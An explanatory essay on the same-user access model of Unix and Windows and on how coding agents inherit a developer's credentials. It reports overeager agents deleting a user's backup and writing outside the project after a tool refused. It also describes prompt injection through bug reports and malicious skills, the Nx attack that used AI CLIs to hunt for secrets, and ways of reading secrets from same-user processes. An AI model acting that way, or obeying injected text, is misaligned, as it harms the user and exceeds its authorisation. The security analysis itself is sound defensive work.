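# The same-user trust model of desktop operating systems and credential exposure

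## How Unix and Windows decide what a program may read

On a desktop computer, whether a program may read a file depends on which user the program runs as, and hardly at all on which program it is. A mail client, a video game and a script from a newly installed software library all run as the user who started them, and each can open any file that user can open. This same-user trust model is the default on Linux and other descendants of Unix and, for ordinary desktop programs, on Windows. macOS also uses it, but adds a consent service, TCC, that guards some kinds of personal data.

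The model matters most for credentials, which are secrets, such as private keys and access tokens for web services, that let their holder act as the user on another system. Software developers tend to have many of them, often in plain files under the home directory. A stolen key usually works from any machine until somebody revokes it. Many developers now also run coding agents, programs in which a language model chooses and executes commands. An agent launched in the usual way gets the same access as the developer's other programs. Engineers disagree about whether to keep the user account as the security boundary, confine every application, or do something in between. Much of the argument depends on what exactly the operating system checks when a program opens a file.

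### A private key on Linux

The kernel is the part of the operating system that does privileged work for programs, such as opening files. It tracks each running program as a process, and each process has a user identifier (UID), the number of the account it belongs to. A new process inherits the UID of the process that started it. Ana, a developer, has an account with UID 1000. When she logs in, the login software checks her password, switches to UID 1000 and starts her desktop. The desktop starts a terminal, the terminal starts a shell, and the shell starts the programs she runs, all with UID 1000. A few programs, such as sudo, are marked to run with the rights of the program file's owner instead. The kernel therefore distinguishes the *effective* UID, which it uses in permission checks, from the UID of the person who launched the program. The two are the same for almost everything Ana runs.

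A Unix file has an owner, a group and nine permission bits. Three bits control whether the owner can read, write and execute the file, three do the same for members of the group, and three for everyone else. Permissions are usually written in octal, with 4 for read, 2 for write and 1 for execute, so mode 0600 lets the owner read and write the file (4 + 2) and gives no one else access.

The owner can change these bits at will, which makes the scheme a form of discretionary access control. *A Guide to Understanding Discretionary Access Control in Trusted Systems* (Jordan, 1987) gives the official definition, written for manufacturers seeking a US Department of Defense security rating. It defines discretionary access control as restricting access by the identity of users and groups, where anyone who holds a permission can pass it on. Under mandatory access control, an administrator writes rules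 that bind the owner too.

Suppose Ana has a private key at `/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519`, which her shell abbreviates to `~/.ssh/id_ed25519`. She owns the file, its mode is 0600, and no passphrase protects it. When a process tries to open it for reading, the kernel goes through these steps, according to Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)*:

1. Starting from the root directory, it looks up `home`, `ana`, `.ssh` and the file name in turn. The process needs search permission on every directory along the way (for a directory, the execute bit has this meaning). Without it the call fails with "Permission denied".
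2. At the file, it selects one group of bits. If the effective UID of the process equals the UID of the file's owner, the first group applies. If not, and the file's group is among the groups of the process, the second applies. Otherwise the third does.
3. It tests the read bit in that group. If the bit is on, the call succeeds, and the process receives a file descriptor, a number through which it can then read the contents.

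(Strictly, Linux compares a "filesystem UID", a relic of an old file server that ordinarily equals the effective UID.)

Three of Ana's programs make the request. The first is ssh, which needs the key to log in to a server. The second is a game she started from the desktop menu. The third is an install script. Many package managers run a script supplied by a software library's author when they fetch the library. The last two rows of the table show processes that are not Ana's.

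| Process | Effective UID | Bits that apply | Can it read the key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ssh | 1000 | owner: read, write | yes |
| the game | 1000 | owner: read, write | yes |
| the install script | 1000 | owner: read, write | yes |
| a program of Ben, another user | 1001 | others: none | no |
| a system backup running as root | 0 | root bypasses the bits | yes |

The first three rows agree because the check has the same inputs each time: a UID, an owner, some groups and nine permission bits. It does not use the program's name, its author or Ana's reason for starting it. As an added precaution, ssh refuses to use a private key whose mode lets other accounts read it. Many users have learned from this refusal that 0600 is the safe setting, but it protects the key only from other accounts.

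A stricter mode would not help. If Ana set the key's mode to 0000, the kernel would stop both ssh and the game from reading it. But any process whose effective UID matches the owner's can change a file's mode, so the game could restore read permission and try again.

A standard Linux kernel cannot take account of how a program came to run, because it lacks the information. *TOMOYO Linux* (Harada, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2026; the English version of a 2012 Japanese paper) compares three copies of the bash shell: one started by a remote login, one by a console login, and one from the console through `su`, a command for switching to another account. All three run the same program file, and a standard kernel cannot determine how each one started. Each process does hold the number of its parent, but the kernel discards its records of processes that have ended, so a process's full ancestry soon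 becomes impossible to trace. The paper's own system, TOMOYO, makes the kernel keep the whole chain of program names from system startup, so that an administrator can write different rules for different chains. Someone has to write those rules, and the ordinary permission check does not use them.

### The same key on Windows

Windows describes a process's identity in an access token, an internal record of the user and the user's groups and privileges. (Web services use the same term for a kind of credential.) The token identifies the user by a security identifier, or SID, which serves the same purpose as a Unix UID. A new process ordinarily gets a copy of its parent's token.

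In Windows, a file has an owner and a discretionary access control list. Each entry in the list allows or denies certain rights to one SID, which may stand for a person or a group. When a process opens the file, Windows reads the list in order and considers only the entries whose SID is also in the process's token. It refuses access if it reaches an entry that denies a requested right. It grants access once the entries that allow rights together cover the whole request, and refuses if the list ends before then.

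On Windows, Ana's key is at `C:\Users\ana\.ssh\id_ed25519`. The access control list on a file in a user's profile typically has three entries, which give full control to Ana, the operating system's own account and the Administrators group. Ssh runs with a token that contains Ana's SID, which matches her entry, so Windows lets it open the file. The game and the install script have the same SID in their tokens, so they can open it too. Unlike Unix's nine permission bits, the list lets Ana name any number of people and give each of them different rights, but she can't name the game because an ordinary desktop program has no SID of its own. A file's owner can also rewrite its list, so, as on Unix, a program running as Ana can undo any restrictions she adds.

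### Integrity levels

Windows Vista added a second check that distinguishes between programs run by the same user. According to Microsoft's *How the Integrity Mechanism Is Implemented in Windows Vista*, the check's main purpose is to restrict less trustworthy applications running under the same account. Every token has an integrity level of low, medium, high or system. Files and other objects can have one too, and Windows treats those without one as medium.

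Nearly everything a person runs has the medium integrity level. A member of the Administrators group gets two linked tokens at logon, both with the same user SID. The medium token is for daily work, and Windows uses its Administrators membership only to deny access, never to grant it. Windows uses the high token after the user approves an administrative task. Services that run under the built-in service accounts have the system level. The low level is for programs that handle untrusted input, and the original example was Internet Explorer in Protected Mode.

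The default policy for files is "no write up", which means that a process cannot modify an object whose level is above its own. This makes no difference in Ana's case, because ssh, the game and the install script all run at medium level, and the key has no label, so it counts as medium too. The access control list still decides whether each program can read the key.

Suppose somebody starts the game at low integrity. Windows stops it from overwriting the key, although the list gives Ana full control. The game can still read the key, because the file policy doesn't restrict reading and the entry for Ana allows it. It can also send the contents to another machine, since a low-integrity process can open network connections and authenticate to other machines as the current user.

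Microsoft chose this deliberately. Its engineers assumed that an attacker had already taken over the browser, and they wanted to limit the attacker's ability to change startup files, the user's documents, browser settings and the behaviour of other programs on the desktop. They considered blocking the browser from reading the user's data but decided against it, because people open documents from the browser and upload pictures to websites, and uploading a file requires reading it. Microsoft states that the mechanism "does not enforce confidentiality". It helps protect Ana's key from being changed but does nothing to keep it secret, and a private key is valuable only while it is secret. Later versions of Windows have a separate sandbox, AppContainer, that can also deny reading.

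### From files to running programs

A program can also get secrets from its environment variables, which are named strings that a process receives when it starts. Many command-line tools take their credentials from these variables, and a child process gets a copy of its parent's. If Ana puts a cloud token into an environment variable in her terminal and then installs a package from that terminal, the install script starts with a copy of the token. It does not have to open a file or pass any check to get it.

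The game did not inherit the terminal's variables, because the desktop started it. On Linux, however, the kernel exposes each process's environment, as it was when the program started, in a file under `/proc`. Another process with the same UID can ordinarily read that file, so the game can go through Ana's processes and collect the variables of each.

Unix systems treat memory in much the same way. They let a debugger attach to a running process, stop it, and read or change its memory, classically on the condition that both processes have the same UID. Programmers need this for their work. But *Yama*, in the Linux kernel documentation, explains that it also lets one compromised program attach to the user's other programs and extract more credentials without tricking the user again. In its example, an attacker who has compromised the chat client Pidgin goes on to the browser, open SSH sessions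 and the agent that holds encryption keys.

Yama, a Linux security module that can be included when the kernel is built, can further restrict which processes may attach to others. An administrator selects one of four modes. Mode 0 keeps the classic rule that a process may attach to any other with the same UID, unless the target has opted out, as ssh-agent does. In mode 1, a process may attach only to its own descendants, but a program can name one other process that may debug it. Browsers and the KDE desktop use this exception for their crash handlers. Mode 2 allows only processes with an administrative capability to attach. Mode 3 prohibits all attaching, and nobody can relax it while the system is running.

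Mode 1 stops the game from attaching to an ssh session that Ana opened in her terminal, because the session is not a descendant of the game. This blocks the route described in the documentation but not the others. Yama restricts attaching, so the environment files under `/proc` remain readable, and it plays no part in the check on opening files. It therefore does not protect a key stored unencrypted on disk, which a thief can read directly from the file instead of from ssh's memory.

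On Windows, a process that wants to inspect another must obtain a handle to it, a reference that carries specific rights. These can include rights to read the target's memory, write to that memory, start a thread inside the process and copy its open handles. By default, the access control list on a process grants these rights to the user who runs it, so the game can obtain a handle to Ana's ssh process and read the key from its memory. Integrity levels restrict access to processes more than access to files, because Windows applies "no read up" as well as "no write up" to processes. A lower-integrity process can do little to a higher one beyond waiting for it, querying limited information about it and terminating it. Microsoft's stated reason is that memory may contain passwords or key material. A low-integrity game therefore could not read the key from ssh's memory, but it could still read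 it from the disk.

### Why encrypting the file does not settle the matter

Applications can encrypt secrets before storing them, but encryption of the kind Windows provides leaves the same-user rule in place. Since Windows 2000, every application has been able to use the Data Protection API, which has one function to encrypt data and another to decrypt it.

NAI Labs' *Windows Data Protection* (2001) describes the version in Windows XP. An application passes its plaintext to the encrypting function, which forwards it to the Local Security Authority, a system process. The system generates a 512-bit random MasterKey for the user, encrypts it with a key derived from her logon credential, typically a hash of her password, and stores the encrypted MasterKey in her profile directory. For each item of data, the system derives a new session key from the MasterKey and some random data, encrypts the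 item, and returns an opaque block of bytes that includes the random data. It never writes the session key to disk. The application is responsible for storing the block. To decrypt, an application passes the block back and receives the plaintext.

Ana never types a password during any of this, because her logon has already supplied what the system needs. The design is meant to provide this convenience, but it also means that the system can identify the caller only as Ana. NAI Labs call it "a small drawback" that all applications running under the same user can access any protected data they know about. A footnote in Microsoft's *Some choices for encrypting data* confirms that one process can save the encrypted bytes to a file and another can decrypt them. The scheme does protect the data from other users. According to Microsoft's *CryptProtectData function (dpapi.h)*, typically only a user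 with the same logon credential can decrypt the data, and usually only on the same computer.

Each application stores its own blocks, so a hostile program must first find them. NAI Labs thought this "somewhat difficult" though "certainly not impossible". That was optimistic, because a widely used application puts its data in the same place on every machine, and anyone who installs a copy can see where.

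The API has two options that add protection. An application can supply an additional secret at encryption, which the system then requires at decryption. But the application must store that secret somewhere, and if it uses an ordinary file, another program can read that file too. The second option makes Windows prompt the user, who can set a separate password for the item. The user's other programs don't have this password, but the user must respond to a prompt each time.

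Other encryption at rest likewise protects data from the user's other programs only if decryption needs something those programs cannot also obtain. Full-disk encryption protects the data on a laptop stolen while switched off, but once Ana has unlocked the disk, the system decrypts each block for any process that passes the permission check, including the game. If her SSH key has a passphrase, the game can still open the file but gets only ciphertext, because the passphrase is not part of her logon. The key is still exposed when Ana types the passphrase and while a process has the decrypted key in memory, where the rules for debuggers and handles apply.

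### Where the rule came from

In the earliest years of computing, the question of what a program may read hardly arose. Schafer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question* that machines stood in locked rooms where only trained staff could touch them, and users handed in their jobs on punched cards or tape. Time-sharing changed this by letting many people use one computer at once, each at a terminal. These people might be competitors, or students and their examiners.

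In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder summarised what designers had learned from shared computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. In its first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, they write that the biggest complication is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user of the same system. They sorted existing systems by the protection they offered. Some offered none against a determined user, including many commercial batch systems still widely used in 1975. Others isolated users completely, as if each had a private computer. A few allowed controlled sharing, with a list of authorised users for each file.

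Saltzer and Schroeder explained the lists with the image of a guard at a door. Each process carries an unforgeable label that identifies the person accountable for its actions, and the guard compares the label with the list. Half a century later, this still fairly describes what happens when Ana's game opens her key. The owners of a shared machine cared about who was responsible, and the label identifies that person. This approach suits a world where people run only programs they wrote themselves or took from a common library, because running a program is then good evidence of wanting what it does.

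"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" does not assume that this will always hold. Its glossary defines confinement as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that the program cannot release it. One of its eight design principles is least privilege, under which every program and every user should operate with only the privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors. Under this principle, someone responsible for very valuable information could have two identities on the system and do unrelated work under the one without access to that information. Ana could do this today by playing her games from a second account, and the kernel's ordinary check would then keep them away from her key.

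By 1987, US government guidance described the gap as a fundamental flaw. Jordan illustrates it with two users, Doe and Drake. Doe has a sensitive file and has set its access control list so that only he can read it. Drake writes a useful utility with a hidden function that copies Doe's file into one of Drake's own. He sets the list on his file so that Doe's processes can write to it, then persuades Doe to try the program. When Doe runs it, the utility works perfectly and also makes the copy. No step breaks a rule, because the utility runs as Doe. The install script in Ana's terminal carries out the same attack, but sends the data over a network connection instead of writing it to another user's file.

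Jordan considers two remedies. The first is to apply least privilege by having the system create a small domain for each process, containing only the objects that process needs, so that a Trojan horse can reach nothing else. The second is a mandatory policy with sensitivity levels. Under this policy, Drake's utility would take on Doe's sensitive level and could still read the file, but the system would not let it write to Drake's non-sensitive file. Jordan judges that without such measures, discretionary controls prevent accidental disclosure and keep honest users from browsing through other people's files, but do not stop someone determined.

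Later writers called this property ambient authority. A program has it when it can use an object just by naming it, because the program's identity already permits the access. For example, in `cat ~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, cat receives a name and opens the file itself, which works only because cat can open everything Ana can. In `cat < ~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, the shell opens the file and gives cat the resulting descriptor. The output is the same, but cat doesn't need permission to open any of Ana's files. Unix has therefore always had a way to grant a program access to one file at a time, but by default it also lets the program open everything else the user can.

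### What the rule still protects

The model protects users from one another, as its designers intended. Ben's process runs with UID 1001, so the third group of bits applies to it and it cannot read Ana's key. If her `.ssh` directory is closed to others, as it normally is, the attempt fails before it reaches the file. This separation is essential on a university server with hundreds of accounts. Windows provides it too, and *Microsoft Windows Security* (Microsoft Press, 2012) links the design to the requirements of C2, a US government security rating that Windows NT 3.5 earned in 1995. The requirements include authenticated logon, control by the owner over who can use a resource, auditing, and the clearing of memory and disk space before another user receives it. Microsoft still treats the separation between users as a security boundary that it commits to defending.

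The model also protects the system from its users. On Linux, shared programs and settings belong to root, and an ordinary process cannot change them. On Windows, administrators and the system have full control over the Program Files directory and the machine-wide part of the registry, the central settings database, while other users can only read and execute. The install script in Ana's terminal can read her key, but with her ordinary rights it cannot replace the kernel, load a driver or tamper with the login program.

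This second protection is weaker than it looks on a machine with a single owner, because the person at the keyboard is usually also the administrator. A program running as Ana can edit her shell's startup file so that the next time she types `sudo`, she runs a fake version that records her password. Windows has a similar weakness. An administrator's medium- and high-integrity processes share one profile and one set of per-user registry settings, and elevated programs often read their configuration from there. Microsoft acknowledges that Windows Vista enforces no strict boundary between the two levels.

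## What a coding agent inherits from the developer who starts it

A coding agent has two parts, a harness and a language model. The harness is a program on the developer's machine that opens files, starts processes and connects to the network. The model usually runs on the vendor's servers. The harness sends the model text, and the model returns text that may contain a command. The harness runs the command and sends back the output. This repeats until the task is finished. The model has no account on the developer's machine and acts there only through processes that belong to the developer.

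### From the terminal to the test runner

Suppose Ana opens a terminal, starts an agent in her project's directory and asks it to fix a failing test. Her shell's startup file has put a GitHub token in the environment variable `GITHUB_TOKEN`. On Linux, a program starts another by copying its own process, including its UID and groups, and the copy then replaces its program with the new one. The starting process supplies the new program's environment variables explicitly, and by convention it passes on all the variables it has.

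1. The shell in the terminal starts the agent. The agent's process now has UID 1000, Ana's groups and a copy of her variables, including the token. It can also reach the same Unix sockets as her other programs. A Unix socket is an address, usually in the file system, through which programs on one machine communicate, and the kernel guards it with permission bits like those of a file. One such socket leads to ssh-agent, which holds decrypted SSH keys and signs with them on request. Another inherited variable contains its path.
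2. The agent starts a shell. The model has returned the command `npm test` (npm is the usual package manager for JavaScript), and the harness needs a shell to run it. The new shell has the same UID and groups, can reach the same sockets and, unless the harness removes some, has the same variables.
3. The shell starts the test runner through npm. The runner loads the project's tests and every library they use, much of it by people Ana has never heard of. All of that code can open her private key, already has her GitHub token and can ask ssh-agent for a signature.

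Groups can matter even more than the UID. Docker, a service that runs programs in isolated containers, typically has root's rights, and many Linux developers belong to a group that can use its socket. A process with access to this socket can make Docker start a container with the whole disk attached. If Ana is in the group, her test runner inherits her membership and can use Docker to read files that her own account has no permission to read.

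An ordinary process cannot give its child a different user's UID, but it can pass on fewer environment variables. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), an analysis of coding agents' security, notes that commands receive cloud and API keys because the harness removed nothing. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) proposes that harnesses remove every variable whose name suggests a secret, which means that a tool that needs a token must get it through an explicit approval. This step is easy to forget. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested how four coding agents treated the boundaries around them, and API keys for OpenAI, Google, Groq and DeepSeek were accidentally left in every agent's environment. On Linux, removing the variables is only a partial remedy, because the harness itself may still have the token, and Ana's other programs can find it there through `/proc`.

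Suppose Ana reads her key by typing `cat ~/.ssh/id_ed25519` in a second terminal, and the test runner opens the same file. Both processes have UID 1000, so the kernel grants both requests, and Windows would do the same. macOS can attribute some requests to the application that started a program, but only for data its consent service guards. A kernel that kept each process's full ancestry, as TOMOYO does, could trace the runner back to the agent, but not determine whether the read began with Ana's request, the model's own guess or a sentence on a web page.

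Services on other machines also cannot distinguish an agent's actions from its human's. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for giving agents their own credentials, lists this among the causes of past incidents. If the agent pushes code with Ana's token, GitHub records a push by Ana.

### A program whose author does not decide what it does

The assumption that people want what their programs do was reasonable for conventional software. The author fixed a program's behaviour before anyone ran it, so a user could rely on the author's reputation and on other users' experience. Ana chose her agent, and she may have good reason to trust its vendor. But the model generates each command during the session, based on her request, the source files, the output of earlier commands and any web pages or bug reports the agent has fetched. The vendor did not decide that the agent would run `npm test`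 this afternoon, or what it will run next.

Strangers write some of the text a coding agent reads. Prompt injection means placing instructions in that text so that the model follows them. For example, a bug report might include a line telling whoever works on it to attach the contents of a certain configuration file. A human developer would find this odd, but a model receives the report in the same stream of text as the developer's request and has no reliable way to tell which to obey. When Anthropic introduced sandboxing for its agent Claude Code, it warned that broad access to a developer's files brings risks, especially with prompt injection.

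Norm Hardy described a similar problem in "The Confused Deputy" (1988). A compiler on a commercial time-sharing system had permission to write in a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One of them gave the name of the system's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it used that permission to carry out the user's request. In Hardy's words, such a program "serves two masters and carries some authority from each". *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* applies this to coding agents, where one master is the person who installed the agent and the other is whatever remote document or tool description it last retrieved.

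The comparison is close but inexact, because Hardy's compiler had authority from two sources, while the agent has only Ana's, and the stranger who writes an injected instruction adds none. This affects how much Hardy's remedy helps. He wanted programs to receive capabilities, which are references that both name an object and grant access to it, as the descriptor does in `cat < ~/.ssh/id_ed25519`. The compiler's user would then have had to pass it an open billing file, which he could not obtain. If Ana gave her agent only the project directory, an injected instruction could no longer reach her SSH key, but it could still misuse anything in the project, including a file of database passwords that the tests need.

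### Hijacked agents, mistaken agents and malicious code

An agent can expose Ana's key even if no one attacks the model and the model makes no error. We can separate the cases by where the decision to read the key comes from.

| Case | Source of the decision to read the key | Would a more reliable model prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent | A stranger's text, which the model obeys | Yes, if it recognised the text as hostile |
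| Mistaken agent | The model's own misjudgement | Yes |
| Malicious code the agent runs | The author of the code | Only by declining to run the code |

Attackers have already hijacked agents through skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that users install to extend an agent. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes skills that direct the agent to read credentials from predictable places and send them to the attacker. One campaign, ClawHavoc, collected API keys, SSH private keys, browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Another, which Zenity Labs reported in July 2026, also collected cloud tokens, package-manager credentials and projects' environment files. Some skills instead include a malicious script that reads the agent's environment variables. Once started, the script needs no further action by the model, and it is harder to detect because reading a variable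 leaves no record of file access.

A mistaken agent has no adversary. It tries to finish the task and goes beyond what the user wanted. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) defines this formally. Let *A* be the set of actions that the user's prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly, and let *R* be a list of sensitive places drawn up in advance, which includes `.ssh`, the shell's command history and hidden configuration files. An action *a* is overeager if

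*a* ∉ *A* and (*a* changes something or *a* reads something in *R*).

Under this definition, looking at an irrelevant source file is harmless, but opening `.ssh` without authorisation counts even if the agent does nothing with the contents. In one test scenario, the user casually asks the agent to clean up a directory of five files. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five, including a backup that held the only copy of a production database address and API key. The agent destroyed credentials instead of leaking them, but it made the same kind of misjudgement about what the user had authorised.

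*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) includes a scenario closer to Ana's key. A user asks the agent to push a branch and open a pull request, then leaves for a two-hour meeting just before a hard cutoff. The GitHub token has a problem, but the agent can access a colleague's token. The scoring guide classifies using that token as misuse of identity, because "the deadline is not authorization". Acceptable responses include a proper attempt to log in again or a plain report that the work is blocked.

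Both works rely on constructed scenarios, so any rate they produce describes how agents respond to those scenarios. No published study appears to have measured how often agents open credential files in developers' everyday sessions, with no attacker and no test. That rate would help in judging how much protection is justified, since an agent could open a credential file by mistake on any working day.

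### The Nx compromise

The best-documented theft involving coding agents is mainly a case of malicious code. Nx is a build tool that many JavaScript projects install through npm. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity*, attackers published several malicious versions of it on 26 August 2025. Datadog Security Labs found that each version contained a script that npm ran automatically after installation on Linux and macOS. The script looked for GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and uploaded what it found to new public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts.

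Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that the script took environment variables and the GitHub and npm tokens directly, then started AI command-line tools already on the machine, including Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q, to find other files worth stealing. The agents ran as child processes of the malware, so they inherited the developer's access through it. A program that starts an agent can also choose its settings, so the agent's own permission prompts and sandbox offer little protection against that program.

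GitGuardian, a company that detects leaked secrets, counted 2,349 credentials from 1,079 compromised developer systems, and more than 1,100 of the credentials remained valid. It also counted over 1,400 repositories that received stolen data, though some accounts mistake the 1,079 systems for repositories. The attackers later used stolen credentials to make 10,767 private repositories public, which exposed another 82,901 secrets.

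None of this required privilege escalation. npm had started the script with the developer's UID, and everything the script looked for was readable under that UID, so it didn't need root, a kernel flaw or another user's password. The case is weaker evidence about agents than it first looks, because ordinary malware could have opened the same files, and this malware had already taken the tokens without using a model. An agent saves the attacker from writing a rule for each unusual place a secret might be, but GitGuardian's totals do not separate what the agents found from what the script found alone, so we can't tell from them how much this helped.

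### What agents' own sandboxes let commands read

A harness can start its commands with tighter restrictions than the user's, and two widely used agents offer this. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When it is on, commands can read the entire computer except certain denied directories, and there is no built-in list of credential files to deny. The sandbox in OpenAI's Codex is on by default. In its default mode, Codex can "read files almost anywhere", as OpenAI describes it, but can write only in the project and has no network access. Both agents can hide `~/.ssh` from commands, but only if the user configures this, which in Codex requires writing a custom profile as described in OpenAI's *Permissions*.

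These defaults resemble the limits on Windows Vista's low-integrity browser, but the agents' sandboxes also restrict network access. A test runner in Codex's default sandbox can read Ana's key but cannot send it anywhere itself. Claude Code's sandbox starts with no approved network destinations and, in its ordinary interactive mode, asks the user when a command tries to reach a new one. A key can still leave the machine in two ways. First, the harness sends whatever a command prints to the model, so a key can reach the vendor's servers even though the command had no connection. Second, much development work needs the network, and if Ana approves access to install a library, the library's install script may be able to read the key and send it out.

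Restrictions pass down the process tree just as rights do. OpenAI's *Sandbox* states that git, package managers and test runners "inherit the same sandbox boundaries" as the command that started them. But these restrictions apply only to processes started inside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not the agent's built-in tool for reading files, which follows separate permission rules. Hooks (commands the user has set to run at certain moments) and local MCP servers (helper programs that connect an agent to other services) also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. MCP servers often have secrets of their own. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% required credentials and 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens.

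### Which protections belong to the agent

*Ring-0 by Default*, an October 2026 preprint by Li, Huang and colleagues, systematically examined how much protection agents add to what the operating system already provides. The researchers surveyed Claude Code, Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and two open platforms, OpenHands and AutoGPT. They took 116 mechanisms, such as file permissions, memory limits and audit logs, from operating-system textbooks and looked for a counterpart of each in the agents' documentation and source code and in the research literature. They judged 11 mechanisms "isomorphic", meaning that the agent had them with essentially the same meaning; 26 "degraded", meaning that the function existed but its protection depended on the model's obedience or on a check that another route bypassed; and 65 "missing", meaning that they found no counterpart. Two other labels cover mechanisms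 whose meaning has changed and problems that are new with agents.

Only four of the 11 isomorphic mechanisms are protections: hooks, separate memory for each process, virtualisation and sandboxing. All four act at the boundary between the agent and its host. File permissions are listed as "inherits user", with the comment that the agent has none of its own. The host operating system also provides the separate memory, with the usual gaps between processes that share a UID.

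Li and colleagues then ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, covering 25 of the mechanisms. They used fresh containers without internet access and connected all three agents to the same model, gpt-6.1-sol. In some runs a script replaced the model and issued the agent's tool calls directly. This distinguishes actions blocked by the harness from model refusals.

Under all three harnesses, a process could read the environment variables, including API keys, of another process run by the same user. When the researchers asked the agents to read such a secret, Codex's agent printed it in five of five runs and Claude Code's in four of five. Gemini's agent also read the secret but masked it before printing in every run. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's behaviour, since no harness enforced anything. The agent's masking would not stop a malicious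 test runner from reading the same secret.

Sub-agents, which an agent starts to handle parts of a task, gained no restrictions of their own. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project exactly when its parent could. Checks also tended to apply to one tool rather than the whole process. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project, but in all five runs with a real model the agent wrote a file there through the shell, four times after the file tool had refused.

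The title somewhat overstates the case, because Ring 0 is the processor mode reserved for the kernel, while an agent that Ana starts has only her rights. It can't access Ben's files or the system's settings unless something like the Docker group gives it access. The evidence is also uneven, since the verdicts on 84 of the 116 mechanisms come from the researchers' reading of documentation and design. The experiments used one model and fixed product versions, without a user present, and five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%. These limits affect the finding about environment variables least, because it follows from a kernel rule that applies to any two programs Ana runs.

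## The case for keeping the user account as the boundary

Several organisations that build desktop software know that one of a user's programs can read another's secrets, and they have decided not to treat this as a vulnerability. They point out that a program running as the user already acts for that user, and can delete files, send messages from the user's accounts and change how other programs start. A barrier between programs protects little if there is some way round it, and it gives the user false confidence. Closing every way round would stop programs from working freely on each other's files, which is much of what people want a computer for. On this view, it is better to defend the account as a whole and not promise to protect the programs inside it from each other.

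Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* explains why the project rejects reports of attacks by software that already runs as the user. Such software can replace program files, edit settings, read anything the account owns and change `PATH`, the list of directories where the shell looks for commands. The FAQ concludes that neither Chrome nor any other application can defend itself against such software.

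In 2013, a critic complained that Chrome would display saved passwords in clear text. Justin Schuh, then head of Chrome's security team, defended the policy in a reply reported by eWeek: "The only strong permission boundary for your password storage is the OS user account." He also refused to add a master password. According to Dark Reading's *Chrome Security Shocker Creates Password Anxiety*, he thought it would give users a false sense of security and encourage dangerous behaviour, while many outside experts thought he had missed the larger point.

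### What Microsoft commits to fixing

Microsoft publishes its criteria for deciding whether to fix a reported flaw in Windows, and last revised them in May 2026. If a flaw violates the goal of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough, Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance. Otherwise, by default, it only considers the flaw for a later version. Listing a boundary is therefore close to promising to address severe violations of it. Microsoft lists ten boundaries, and three of them bear on Ana's key.

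| Boundary | What Microsoft undertakes to prevent | Does it keep the key from the game? |
|---|---|---|
| User | One user reaching another's code and data without authorisation | No, because the game runs as Ana |
| Process | An "unauthorized" process reaching another process's code and data | No, because Windows authorises the game by default |
| AppContainer | A sandboxed process reaching outside its sandbox, except as its capabilities allow | Yes, if the game runs in an AppContainer without access to the key |

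The process boundary does not protect ssh from the game because it only keeps out "unauthorized" processes. Microsoft does not define that word in the criteria, but Windows by default authorises a user's processes to read one another's memory, so the game crosses no boundary when it reads ssh's. If Ben's process found a way to do the same, Microsoft would regard that as a flaw.

Files work the same way. Microsoft also commits to fixing security flaws in a feature it calls Windows Resource Access Control, which prevents an identity from accessing a file without explicit authorisation. But Microsoft defines an identity as a user or a group, so Ana's entry on the key's access list authorises every ordinary program she starts.

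Microsoft's *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't*, which the Edge team wrote for people seeking bug bounties, addresses one of the most common reports the team receives, that someone has opened Edge's password database on their own computer and seen their own passwords. It explains that the encryption, which depends on the Data Protection API, is mainly a deterrent, because a determined program can inject code into Edge and collect the passwords as the browser reads them from disk. Injection takes three system calls, and free tools exist for it. The team blames this weakness on the "extremely loose process separation" of desktop operating systems and mentions continuing investment in mitigations.

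Under another rule in the criteria, a Windows component is not a boundary unless Microsoft names it as one. A user could easily mistake two features for boundaries. User Account Control asks for consent before a program makes system-wide changes, and Controlled Folder Access guards chosen folders against programs that may be malicious. Microsoft lists both as defence in depth, its term for features that help against a threat but have limitations by design. It pays no bounty for bypasses of either feature and does not commit to fixing them, though it may do so in a later release.

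The policy for User Account Control goes back to Windows Vista. Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, wrote in 2007 that the designers had deliberately left paths open for compatibility and ease of use. Neowin's *Microsoft: UAC not a Security Feature* quotes him as saying that possible attacks along those paths, "regardless of ease or scope, are not security bugs".

The criteria give the position less support than this history suggests. AppContainer separates programs run by the same user, and Microsoft commits to fixing escapes from it. In the 2026 revision Microsoft also added protections for keys and credentials, one of which should stop even an attacker with administrator rights from exporting a protected private key in plain text. Microsoft evidently believes that some barriers inside an account can hold, though it declines to promise that ordinary desktop programs, started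 in the ordinary way, are safe from one another.

### The GNOME Keyring dispute

A similar policy came under challenge on Linux in 2018, over the password store of the GNOME desktop. GNOME Keyring encrypts passwords and keys under a master password, which on most systems is the user's login password. Chrome, the network manager and other programs store credentials in it. They reach it through the Secret Service API, a set of requests that travel over D-Bus, the message system that Linux desktop programs use to communicate. Each logged-in user has a session bus of their own. On Ana's machine it works like this:

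1. Ana logs in, and the login software uses her password to unlock the keyring.
2. Chrome saves the password for her bank in the keyring.
3. The game connects to Ana's session bus, which accepts the connection because the game runs as Ana.
4. The game requests the saved password with a call named `GetSecret`, and the keyring returns it without a prompt.

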